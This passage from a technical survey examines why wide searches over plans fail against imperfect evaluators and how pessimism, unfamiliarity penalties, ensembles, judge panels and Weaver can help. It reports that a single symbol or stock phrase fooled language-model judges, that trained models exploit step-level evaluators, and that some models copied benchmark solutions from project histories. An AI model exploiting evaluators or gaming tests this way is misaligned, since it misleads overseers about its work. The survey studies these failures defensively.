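A bigger problem is the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Real evaluators are useful only because they generalise. Someone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that one in another city is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between them. They argue that this doesn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But the theorem still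 leaves out regularities in people's values that extend across groups. It shows that strong optimisation is hopeless if preferences have no learnable structure, but how far that applies to human preferences remains open.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, optimising some objective to some limited strength improves on the starting point. The agent in this theorem maximises its score minus a KL penalty, starting from the best policies available without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The theorem requires only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others.

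The reason is easy to see for very weak optimisation. Raising the pressure λ slightly above zero makes policies with above-average scores slightly more likely, and at λ = 0

rate of change of expected true value = covariance of score and true value

If the objective and true value are positively correlated among the starting policies, a little optimisation has to help. Gao and colleagues measured this early rise, which came before true value began to fall. The theorem doesn't specify which objective to use or when to stop, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. It supports the claim that limited optimisation can be worthwhile, but not the paper's stronger suggestion that the right limit yields valuable outcomes.

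Marklund and colleagues also note that tighter limits reduce the value a system can produce. They prefer an agent that keeps learning what people want while it acts, for instance by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover objectives that change this way.

### The price of a uniform limit

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also cites lost performance as the reason for doubting that less aggressive optimisation is worthwhile. Limiting the search to 10 plans instead of 1,000 can give up more than half of the benefit. With a perfect evaluator and normally distributed true values, the best of 1,000 plans averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10 averages only 1.54.

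A limit that gives up this much is also hard to maintain, because loosening it slightly nearly always brings a visible gain, and the added risk is hidden until something goes wrong. A limit derived from a measured error, as in Gillen's proposal, may be easier to defend than one picked by hand.

The objection is weaker if the limit varies with the stakes. In the earlier example, a total risk of 1% over 1,000 decisions allowed only 10 candidates for each. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 decisions can cause a catastrophe and the designer knows which. The same total risk then allows 1,000 candidates for each of those 10, and the other 990 need no limit. But if the designer wrongly classes a dangerous decision as harmless, the search on that decision has no limit.

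## Keeping the search where the evaluator is reliable

A designer can keep drawing many candidates but distrust high scores on plans that the evaluator has probably misjudged. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *pessimism*, which means assuming that when a score is uncertain, the plan's true value is near the low end of the plausible range. Shrinkage is similar, but it requires knowing how noisy each score is, and designers usually don't.

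### Two numbers that limit any search

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how well a search can do with a given evaluator and base distribution. They describe the evaluator by its mean squared error on ordinary plans:

ε² = average of (score − true value)² over plans drawn from the base distribution

If true values lie between 0 and 1, an evaluator with ε = 0.01 might be off by 0.01 on every plan, or it might be off by 1 on one plan in 10,000 and right about the rest.

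They describe the base distribution by how easily it produces the plans the designer wants. A *comparison policy* is any rule for picking plans that the designer would like the search to match. Each plan's ratio is the probability that the comparison policy picks it divided by its probability in the base distribution. The *coverage coefficient*, C, is the average of this ratio over the plans the policy picks. For example, if one base plan in 16 is good and the policy picks at random among the good ones, each good plan has a ratio of 16, so C = 16. A high C means that the base distribution rarely produces the plans the designer wants.

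The *regret* of a search is the expected true value of the comparison policy's plan minus that of the search's plan. Huang and colleagues prove that, when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee a regret below ¼√(Cε²) if it can only draw plans from the base distribution and look at their scores and probabilities. This is because an evaluator with a small average error can still be quite wrong about the plans that matter. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, it could be wrong by 0.04 on one plan in 16 and right about all the others. If the comparison policy picks those plans, no number of candidates will reveal the mistake.

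### What best-of-N can guarantee

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on regret. With true values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, it is

regret ≤ C/N + √(Nε²)

The first term is the loss from searching too little. Since the ratio averages C, it can exceed N for at most a fraction C/N of the comparison policy's picks. A search over N candidates may miss plans that rare, and the loss from missing one is at most 1.

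The second term is the loss from the evaluator's errors. Best-of-N makes no plan more than N times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the average squared error on its choices is at most Nε², and the average error is at most √N·ε. In unlucky cases, the error can come close to this limit. Suppose ε = 0.01 and N = 2,500, and the evaluator overrates one plan in 2,500 by 0.5. The search then draws at least one such plan 63% of the time and may well choose it.

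To find the best N, set the slope of the limit to zero:

−C/N² + ε/(2√N) = 0, so N = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

At this N the second term is twice the first, and their sum is about 1.9 × (Cε²)^(1/3). As ε falls, the best number of candidates grows in proportion to ε^(−2/3) and the limit on regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3). The table shows the two terms for C = 16.

| Candidates (N) | C/N | √(Nε²), ε = 0.01 | Sum, ε = 0.01 | Sum, ε = 0.001 |
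|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 217 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 1,008 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When ε is ten times smaller, the best N rises from 217 to 1,008 and the limit on regret falls from 0.22 to 0.05. Both change by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. A better evaluator therefore justifies a wider search. A designer who improves the evaluator but leaves N at 217 gets only part of the benefit.

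The limit √(Cε²) would fall by the full factor of ten. Best-of-N can't match this in general. For any N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with small C on which best-of-N has regret of at least about ε^(2/3), so knowing C and ε is not enough to choose an N that always does better.

Best-of-N does better when none of the comparison policy's picks are extremely rare in the base distribution. If C∞ is the largest ratio for any plan and C is the average ratio, the first term becomes e^(−N/C∞), which shrinks much faster than C/N. With C∞ = 16 and ε = 0.01, about 74 candidates reduce the sum to roughly 0.10. However, C∞ can be much larger than C. If a comparison policy has a ratio of 2 for 99% of its picks and 1,000 for the other 1%, C is about 12 but C∞ is 1,000. Huang and colleagues expect such large gaps to be common.

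### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, N sets both how many plans the search samples and how strongly it favours the top-scoring ones. Huang and colleagues propose a method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, that controls these separately.

It relies on an inequality that holds for any selection rule. If the plans that a rule selects have coverage coefficient S relative to the base distribution, the evaluator's average error on them is at most √(Sε²). The method therefore looks for the selection rule with the highest value of

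average score − β × ½(S − 1)

The quantity ½(S − 1) is the χ² divergence from the base distribution, and β sets how heavily it counts. The best rule multiplies each plan's base probability by a weight:

weight = (score − t)/β if the score is above t, and 0 otherwise

Here t is a cut-off that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The system can't compute t exactly, because that would require the score of every possible plan, so it works from samples:

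1. Draw N candidates from the base distribution and score them.
2. Find the t at which the candidates' weights average 1. Lowering t raises the weights, so only one value works, and a computer finds it quickly after sorting the scores.
3. Draw a second set of N candidates and go through them one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − t)/(1 − t), where 1 is the highest possible score.
4. Carry out the first accepted plan. If the system accepts none, draw one more plan and use that.

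Step 3 is *rejection sampling*. A plan's chance of acceptance is proportional to its weight, so the accepted plan's distribution is very close to the intended one.

An invented example shows how this differs from best-of-N. Out of every 1,000 base plans, 999 are worth 0.80 and score 0.80, and one is worth nothing but scores 0.81. Best-of-10,000 almost always picks the worthless plan because it uses only the ranking. With β = 0.02, the cut-off t is about 0.78, so the ordinary plans have a weight of 1.0 and the worthless plan has a weight of 1.5. The worthless plan's probability rises from 0.1% to only 0.15%. Even with the maximum score of 1, its probability would be only 1.1%. A small advantage in score produces only a small increase in probability, however many candidates the system draws.

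The same caution hurts performance when the evaluator is right. If the rare plan really were worth 1, a system with β = 0.02 would miss it 99% of the time, while one with β = 0.0001 would pick it almost every time, given enough candidates.

Drawing more candidates only makes t more accurate and failure to accept any plan less likely. The strength of selection stays where β puts it. Once N is large enough, the limit on regret no longer depends on N:

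regret ≤ √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

The term βC is the regret from too much caution, and ε²/β is the regret from trusting the scores too much. They balance at β = ε/√C, where all three terms equal √(Cε²). Up to a constant, this is the best that any method can guarantee. Reducing ε tenfold now lowers the limit on regret tenfold instead of 4.6-fold. To benefit, the system also needs more candidates, roughly √C/ε. With C = 16, that is 400 for ε = 0.01 and 4,000 for ε = 0.001. No method of this kind can avoid the growth with 1/ε.

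Replacing the χ² penalty with a KL penalty would make each weight proportional to e^(score/β). Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this weighting can miss the best guarantee whatever the value of β. It can also require around e^(1/β) candidates, compared with around 1/β for InferenceTimePessimism. For β = 0.05, that is about 500 million candidates compared with 20.

The main practical difficulty is choosing β, because its formula depends on C and ε, and designers seldom know either. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the three terms add up to 0.12 at the best β. If β is ten times too large or too small, they add up to 0.44, which is worse than the 0.22 for best-of-N with the best N. This comparison is rough because it omits constants. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a decline in results as N grows. If the method starts out doing better than the limit, it can get worse until it reaches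 the limit.

### How it did in experiments

Huang and colleagues used small open language models to generate about 20,000 answers to each question in GSM8K, MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of the MMLU test. Four reward models evaluated the answers, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, with about 8 billion. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and InferenceTimePessimism used up to that many, with whichever β worked best. The table shows some of the results as the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single unselected answer.

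| Language model and task | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12% | +4% | +64% | +53% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20% | +10% | +102% | +91% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −6% | +1% | +13% | +12% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3% | +3% | +22% | +27% |

With the weak evaluator, pessimism prevented most of the damage but gained little. With the strong evaluator, it sometimes gave up part of the benefit, and clearly did for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. Many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a value where best-of-N often does badly. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally.

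Huang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. Answers on these tasks are either right or wrong, so the best comparison policy picks evenly among the correct ones. All its ratios are then the same, so C∞ equals C and best-of-N is already close to the best guarantee. They expect a bigger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a whole proof, but did not test this.

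They also plotted the scores for one GSM8K question. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring correct answer scored above every wrong one, so best-of-N with a large enough N would always find a correct answer. In such a case, pessimism cannot improve the result and may make it worse.

For any fixed β, accuracy mostly held steady or rose as N grew. It dipped slightly when β was small, because the tested version used best-of-N when it accepted no candidate.

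### Marking down unfamiliar plans

InferenceTimePessimism limits how much any high score can count, without asking whether the particular plan is unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this as too conservative, because it also holds back unusual plans that are good. The paper's own method, *caution*, estimates how unfamiliar each candidate is and lowers its score accordingly:

revised score = score − λ × unfamiliarity

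The search then keeps the candidate with the highest revised score. The name "caution" is the reverse of "curiosity", a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, so that it explores them. Caution uses the same prediction error as a penalty.

To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers take the reward model's internal representation of an answer after its first ten layers. They train a second, smaller network to predict this representation, using ordinary answers that the language model wrote to training questions. The second network learns to predict typical answers well and makes larger errors on unusual ones, so its squared error is used as the measure of unfamiliarity. Training requires questions but no correctness labels, and the check takes about as much computation per candidate as the scoring itself.

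The researchers trained the detector only on GSM8K questions, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics (MATH-500), and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated the answers, and the main evaluator was OASST. In the table, the first figure is the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, and the second is the accuracy at 512.

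| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score and unfamiliarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Unfamiliarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. The paper describes accuracy as rising throughout, but its table shows a 1.5-point drop. It also reports a 15.5% improvement, which compares caution's peak accuracy with that of score-only selection at 512 candidates. When both methods use 512 candidates, the improvement is 9.6 points, or 13%.

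On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was so misleading there that combining it with caution still left a large decline on BigBench-Hard. This result is better evidence for distrusting that reward model than for any particular way of correcting its scores.

Two GSM8K answers suggest that the detector may respond partly to formatting. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. With the penalty, a short, correct answer to a question about a pet shop rose from 976th to first. Only the correct answer gave the final number in the required format. The researchers note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all are formatted correctly, so some of the measured gain may come from filtering out badly formatted answers.

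The results depend on how the detector is built. When the researchers replaced the reward model's representation with that of a random network, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 75%. A larger predictor matched the representation more closely but gave slightly worse results, probably because it also predicted the unusual answers well. A designer therefore can't judge the detector by its training error.

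The paper also has a theorem in which caution beats best-of-N, but the theorem assumes that the score is the true value plus a normal error that depends on separate features of the answer. Under this assumption, ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving as N grows. The theorem shows how caution can recover value lost to noise, but it doesn't explain the decline in the experiments.

There are several ways in which caution could fail:

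- A common mistake looks familiar. The detector learns from the language model's ordinary answers, both right and wrong, so it has no reason to flag an error that the model often makes.
- A brilliant plan may look as strange as a bad one. This matters most for problems where the ordinary answers are all wrong.
- A wide enough search may find plans that fool the detector and the evaluator together, and a generator that deliberately aims for high revised scores could find them sooner. The experiments stopped at 512 blind draws.
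- The right value of λ depends on how unreliable the evaluator is. On GSM8K, moderately strong penalties all worked well, but BigBench-Hard called for ignoring the score entirely.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

A designer can also treat disagreement between evaluators as a sign of possible error. An *ensemble* is a group of evaluators, such as reward models trained from different random starting points, that all score the same plan. A conservative ensemble uses the lowest score, or the average score minus a penalty for variance.

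Suppose three reward models give plan A scores of 7, 7 and 7, and plan B scores of 10, 9 and 3. Plan B has the higher average, 7.3 compared with 7. But its lowest score is 3, and subtracting half the variance reduces its average to 2.6, so both conservative rules choose plan A.

How well an ensemble works depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five members overrates 1% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate only one bad plan in 10 billion, so taking the lowest score is very safe. If a tenth of each member's mistakes are common to all five, they all overrate about one bad plan in 1,000. A search that draws 1,000 bad plans then has a 63% chance of including at least one that the whole ensemble overrates. Adding members that share these mistakes doesn't help, and neither does penalizing disagreement, because the members agree on these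 plans.

Reward models are likely to share mistakes because developers train them on similar comparisons, in which longer or better formatted answers often win. *From Curiosity to Caution* found that best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew with each of three reward models. This is consistent with shared errors but doesn't show that the models overrated the same answers. The paper also cites 2023 work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that using ensembles makes reward models harder to exploit but doesn't eliminate the problem.

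Another objection to ensembles is that they need several reward models. Training a good one can take about as much computation as training the language model it judges, and organisations often have only one for a given subject. Caution needs just one reward model and a small extra network. An ensemble is more attractive when a designer already has several evaluators that work in different ways, because their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

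### Soft best-of-N

*Soft best-of-N* is a simpler way to avoid always choosing the top-scoring candidate. It draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). A large β means trusting the score, the opposite of its role in InferenceTimePessimism. At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

With scores between 0 and 1, the rule makes no plan more than e^β times as likely as in the base distribution (about 20 times for β = 3), even with unlimited candidates. It can therefore also limit how strong selection gets as N grows. However, its exponential weights are the same as those of a KL penalty, so the weakness that Huang and colleagues describe applies when N is large.

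Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive upper bounds on regret for both soft and ordinary best-of-N. Their bound for ordinary best-of-N doesn't grow with N. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but the bound uses the evaluator's largest error on any plan instead of its average error on ordinary plans. If even the largest error is small, a wider search can't find a plan that the evaluator badly overrates. If the evaluator is badly wrong about a few rare plans, the bound guarantees nothing.

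The upper limit for the soft version replaces the largest error with an average that gives large errors extra weight, and adds a term for not always taking the best candidate. Some value of β can therefore give a lower limit than ordinary best-of-N when the evaluator has large errors, but ordinary best-of-N has the lower limit when it has none. Comparing upper limits doesn't prove that either rule does better in practice. Both limits grow as the top-scoring answers become rarer in the base distribution. A single long text has a tiny probability, so the limits are likely to be far too loose for most language-model tasks.

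Aminian and colleagues also tested the rule on provocative questions, using answers from a language model with 1 billion parameters. Another language model scored the selected answers for harmlessness. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. But the scores stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 whatever the value of β. With a strong reward model they reached about 0.85, so replacing the reward model made far more difference than softening the selection.

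## Making the evaluator more accurate

In the experiments on soft best-of-N, a better reward model helped far more than a gentler selection rule. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training comparisons usually help. A designer can also ask several judges, combine different kinds of evaluators, or give a judge more information. Whether these changes improve the search depends on which errors they remove.

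### Accuracy at the top of the scores

A wide search nearly always picks a plan with one of the highest scores, so the evaluator's accuracy on those plans matters more than its average accuracy. Suppose two evaluators score the same 1,000 ordinary plans, half of them good, as low, high or top. Both give low scores to 400 of the bad plans and 100 of the good ones. If high and top scores count as approval, each evaluator judges 80% of the plans correctly. Each gives the top score to 20 plans, but 19 of evaluator A's top-scoring plans are good, compared with 5 of evaluator B's.

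| Candidates (N) | Chance of a good plan with A | Chance of a good plan with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 72% |
| 100 | 93% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 25% |

Iyengar proves that, as N grows, the chance of success approaches the fraction of top-scoring plans that succeed, which is 95% and 25% in the two cases here. A test on 100 ordinary plans would probably miss the difference, because only about two of them would get the top score. The designer has to check the plans the search selects at the N it will use.

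The test should also compare candidates for the same task. Iyengar measured how often a language-model judge scored a correct repair above a wrong one on a set of real software faults. The judge did so 79% of the time when the two repairs could come from different faults, but 75% of the time when both were for the same fault. Part of its apparent skill came from giving higher scores to repairs for easy faults, which doesn't help in choosing among repairs for one fault.

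Evaluators with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in how often the answers they accept are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect evaluators, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. A reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If half of all answers are correct, the judge is right 75% of the time and the reward model 79%. But if only one answer in ten is correct, 22% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, compared with 77% for the reward model. The comparison is rough because the reward model's test used wrong answers with artificially introduced errors.

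Error rates measured on ordinary answers can also greatly understate how often a judge errs on answers that exploit it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, submitting a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against an evaluator that scores each step of an argument. Rephrasing the trained model's answers removed 43% of the gain in score.

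### When more votes help

A designer with an unreliable judge can ask it several times, or ask several judges, and take the majority verdict. Suppose a single call accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the calls err independently, the majority of nine calls accepts only 10%. Now suppose 40% of wrong answers are persuasive and pass 75% of calls, while the other 60% never pass. A single call still accepts 30% of wrong answers, but the majority of nine accepts 38%, because it accepts nearly all the persuasive ones.

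Voting also changes how many correct answers pass. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one call accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that the majority of k calls accepts. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are proportional to T/F, so k calls lower the precision exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

Voting lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In the example with persuasive answers, it increases false acceptances by a factor of 1.27. If one call already accepts 90% of correct answers, voting can increase true acceptances by a factor of at most 1.11, so precision falls. If every correct answer has a 70% chance of passing each call, a majority vote of nine calls accepts 90% of them, which is an increase by a factor of 1.29. Precision then rises slightly, even though voting also accepts more wrong answers.

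Iyengar checked the condition on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to questions from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each call went to one of eight language-model judges at random.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | 72%, unchanged | 57% → 64% |
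| Change in success, depending on N | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, the gain grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with 4 to 4.8 points with 64.

A designer can use a small labelled sample to find out which case applies, but averaging the judges' error rates over all tasks gives a misleading forecast. On GPQA with 64 candidates, the forecast gain was 10.0 points, about twice the actual gain, because the error rates varied with question difficulty.

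### How many judges a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise shared errors by an *effective number* of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error rate is the same as for this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.4, even a thousand judges are equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones.

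*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the most common verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

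Unanimity was also weak evidence, since the nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But the effective number of independent judges was also about 2 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

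More accurate judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on 400 pairs of answers. The second panel in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the third adds three Gemini models.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
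| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Prompting each small model in a second way doubled the number of judges to ten, but on a larger set of pairs those ten were equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges. Frontier judges' errors correlated as strongly across companies as within one, so using different companies' models didn't make the judges more independent. Frontier and small models shared few errors, so combining them raised the effective number of independent judges the most.

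Even so, the three frontier models alone made the most accurate panel on these pairs. A high effective number doesn't compensate for weak judges, so a designer should compare any panel with its best members. But on a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

The frontier correlation may be overstated, because if some reference answers are wrong, all accurate judges will appear to err on the same pairs. Hossain and colleagues tested this by deliberately flipping some reference answers, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this result for the small models, which make many errors of their own.

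A panel of judges can be much less accurate than its best member. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tests judgements of plausibility, a panel of five judges scored 33% by majority vote, although its best member scored 47%. All 11 judges in the study failed the same 5 of 30 items, so no voting rule could have corrected those errors.

### When the generator gets stronger

An evaluator's error rates depend on whose plans it judges. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs from each of 17 language models that passed the tests that come with HumanEval. The share rose with the models' ability (a rank correlation of 0.97), from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The same pattern appeared on MBPP and CodeContests. A strong model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so a short list of tests catches fewer of them.

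Iyengar compared reward models' scores for answers from two Llama models on MATH-500 and found no consistent tendency to accept more wrong answers from the larger model once each model had its own passing score. Each passing score was set so that 90% of that model's correct answers passed. Under this rule, 9 of the 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter model than from the 8-billion-parameter one, which is about what chance would produce. With the same passing score for both models, 16 of the 19 did so, but they also gave the larger model's correct answers higher scores.

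For these reward models, recalibrating the threshold removed the effect. A best-of-N search with one generator doesn't need recalibration, because raising all the scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust, and the only way to improve it is to write better tests.

A designer should measure the evaluator's accuracy again whenever the generator changes. Someone who tested the HumanEval checks on Vicuna-7B and then switched to GPT-4o would underestimate the false positive rate by a factor of 20.

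Having a model read the programs that pass may not solve the problem either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), three models were good at recognising wrong programs that had passed the tests when a model with 1.5 billion parameters had written them. Two frontier models scored only 0.59 to 0.64, slightly better than chance, when they had written the programs themselves. Two models are too few for a general rule, but the result suggests that a strong model has trouble recognising its own mistakes when they pass the tests.

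### Errors in widely used tests

Even widely used tests can contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults that developers have used since 2024 to compare AI programmers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised against using it any longer. The company had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. All the frontier models it tested could also reproduce the original human-written repairs, so high scores partly reflected what the models had seen in training.

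OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks has risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited this set too, it found about 30% of the tasks flawed and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the flaws to taking tasks from real software projects, because such tasks can be too strict, too vague or misleading as tests. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

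If 30% of the tasks in the public set are flawed, a model that passes 80.3% of the set must pass at least a third of the flawed tasks. Either many of the flaws don't prevent a good solution from passing, or the models have some other way of learning what the tests require.

If a task's tests reject nearly every correct solution, a longer search can't make up for it, and more attempts mainly give the system more chances to submit something wrong. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether such tests occur in practice, but the audits make it seem likely.

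### Combining weak evaluators with Weaver

A panel vote gives every judge equal weight, although some are much better than others. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025) developed *Weaver*, which combines many unreliable evaluators and weights each by its estimated accuracy. They used 33 reward models and language-model judges.

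Weaver first turns all scores into accept or reject votes and discards the least useful evaluators. It then estimates the true and false positive rates of the others with very few labelled answers. A small sample, 1% of the questions, gives the share p of correct answers. If the errors of evaluators i and j are independent, then

P(i accepts) = p·τᵢ + (1 − p)·fᵢ

P(i and j both accept) = p·τᵢ·τⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢ·fⱼ

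Weaver can compute the left-hand sides without labels showing which answers are correct, so it finds the rates that best fit all the pairs at once. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

For example, suppose half of the answers are correct. One evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and two others each accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the first accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, even though a majority vote would reject it.

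The researchers drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and averaged the accuracy over four mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect evaluator | 91.9% |

Choosing answers by the unweighted average of the ten reward models' scores was hardly better than taking the first answer. Weaver slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model of the time, which scored 86.7% with one answer per question.

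Iyengar's results with Weaver's scores are less favourable. On MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, but on 646 GPQA questions it gave about 43%, less than checking candidates with a single judge call (46% to 49%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on a different, smaller selection of GPQA questions, with answers from a newer Llama model. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is large enough that nobody should adopt Weaver for a new task without testing it on that task.

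Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes evaluators' errors are independent. Two evaluators that make the same mistakes agree often, so the equations overestimate their accuracy. The findings on judge panels suggest that shared mistakes are common. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also saw the gains shrink as they added evaluators, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver performed poorly on the AIMO 2024 competition problems, where very few candidates were correct.

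Running all the evaluators on 100 answers takes about 35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). To reduce this, the researchers trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in computation, but it also lists 1.01 exaFLOPs for the small model, which would be a 97% reduction. The 1.01 figure may include generating the answers. Either way, most of the computation happens before the small model is ready, and the model learns to judge one kind of task.

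### Giving the judge more to work with

A reward model usually returns only a number. In *generative verification*, a language model writes out its reasoning about a candidate before giving a verdict, which uses more computation for each judgement. *OSReward* (2026) tested this on judges that decide from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Reasoning before the verdict improved every judge, but by only 0.4 percentage points for the strongest, compared with 2.8 for the weakest. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting improved its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%.

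Having a model check its own answers may not improve its results. In the Weaver experiments, a method that used self-checks averaged about 68%, no better than submitting the first answer. A method that used several separate checks of each answer reached 71.6%, slightly less than choosing the most common answer.

Another approach is to show the judge a critique of the plan, or a debate in which one model attacks the plan and another defends it. The condition for voting applies here too, because the effect on precision depends on how the help changes T and F. Suppose half of the plans are good and an unaided judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so its precision is 75%. If critiques reduce these acceptance rates to 60% and 10%, precision rises to 86%, but the search needs more candidates to find one the judge accepts. If the critic is equally convincing against good and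 bad plans, the judge accepts fewer of both and precision stays the same.

Help can also make a judge too lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested how seeing an earlier audit and repair affects judges when they check mathematical solutions. One judge, Ministral, wrongly flagged a smaller share of correct solutions, by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of flawed solutions it caught also fell, from 96.9% to 95.7%. In the paper, this counts as an improvement because the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones rose.

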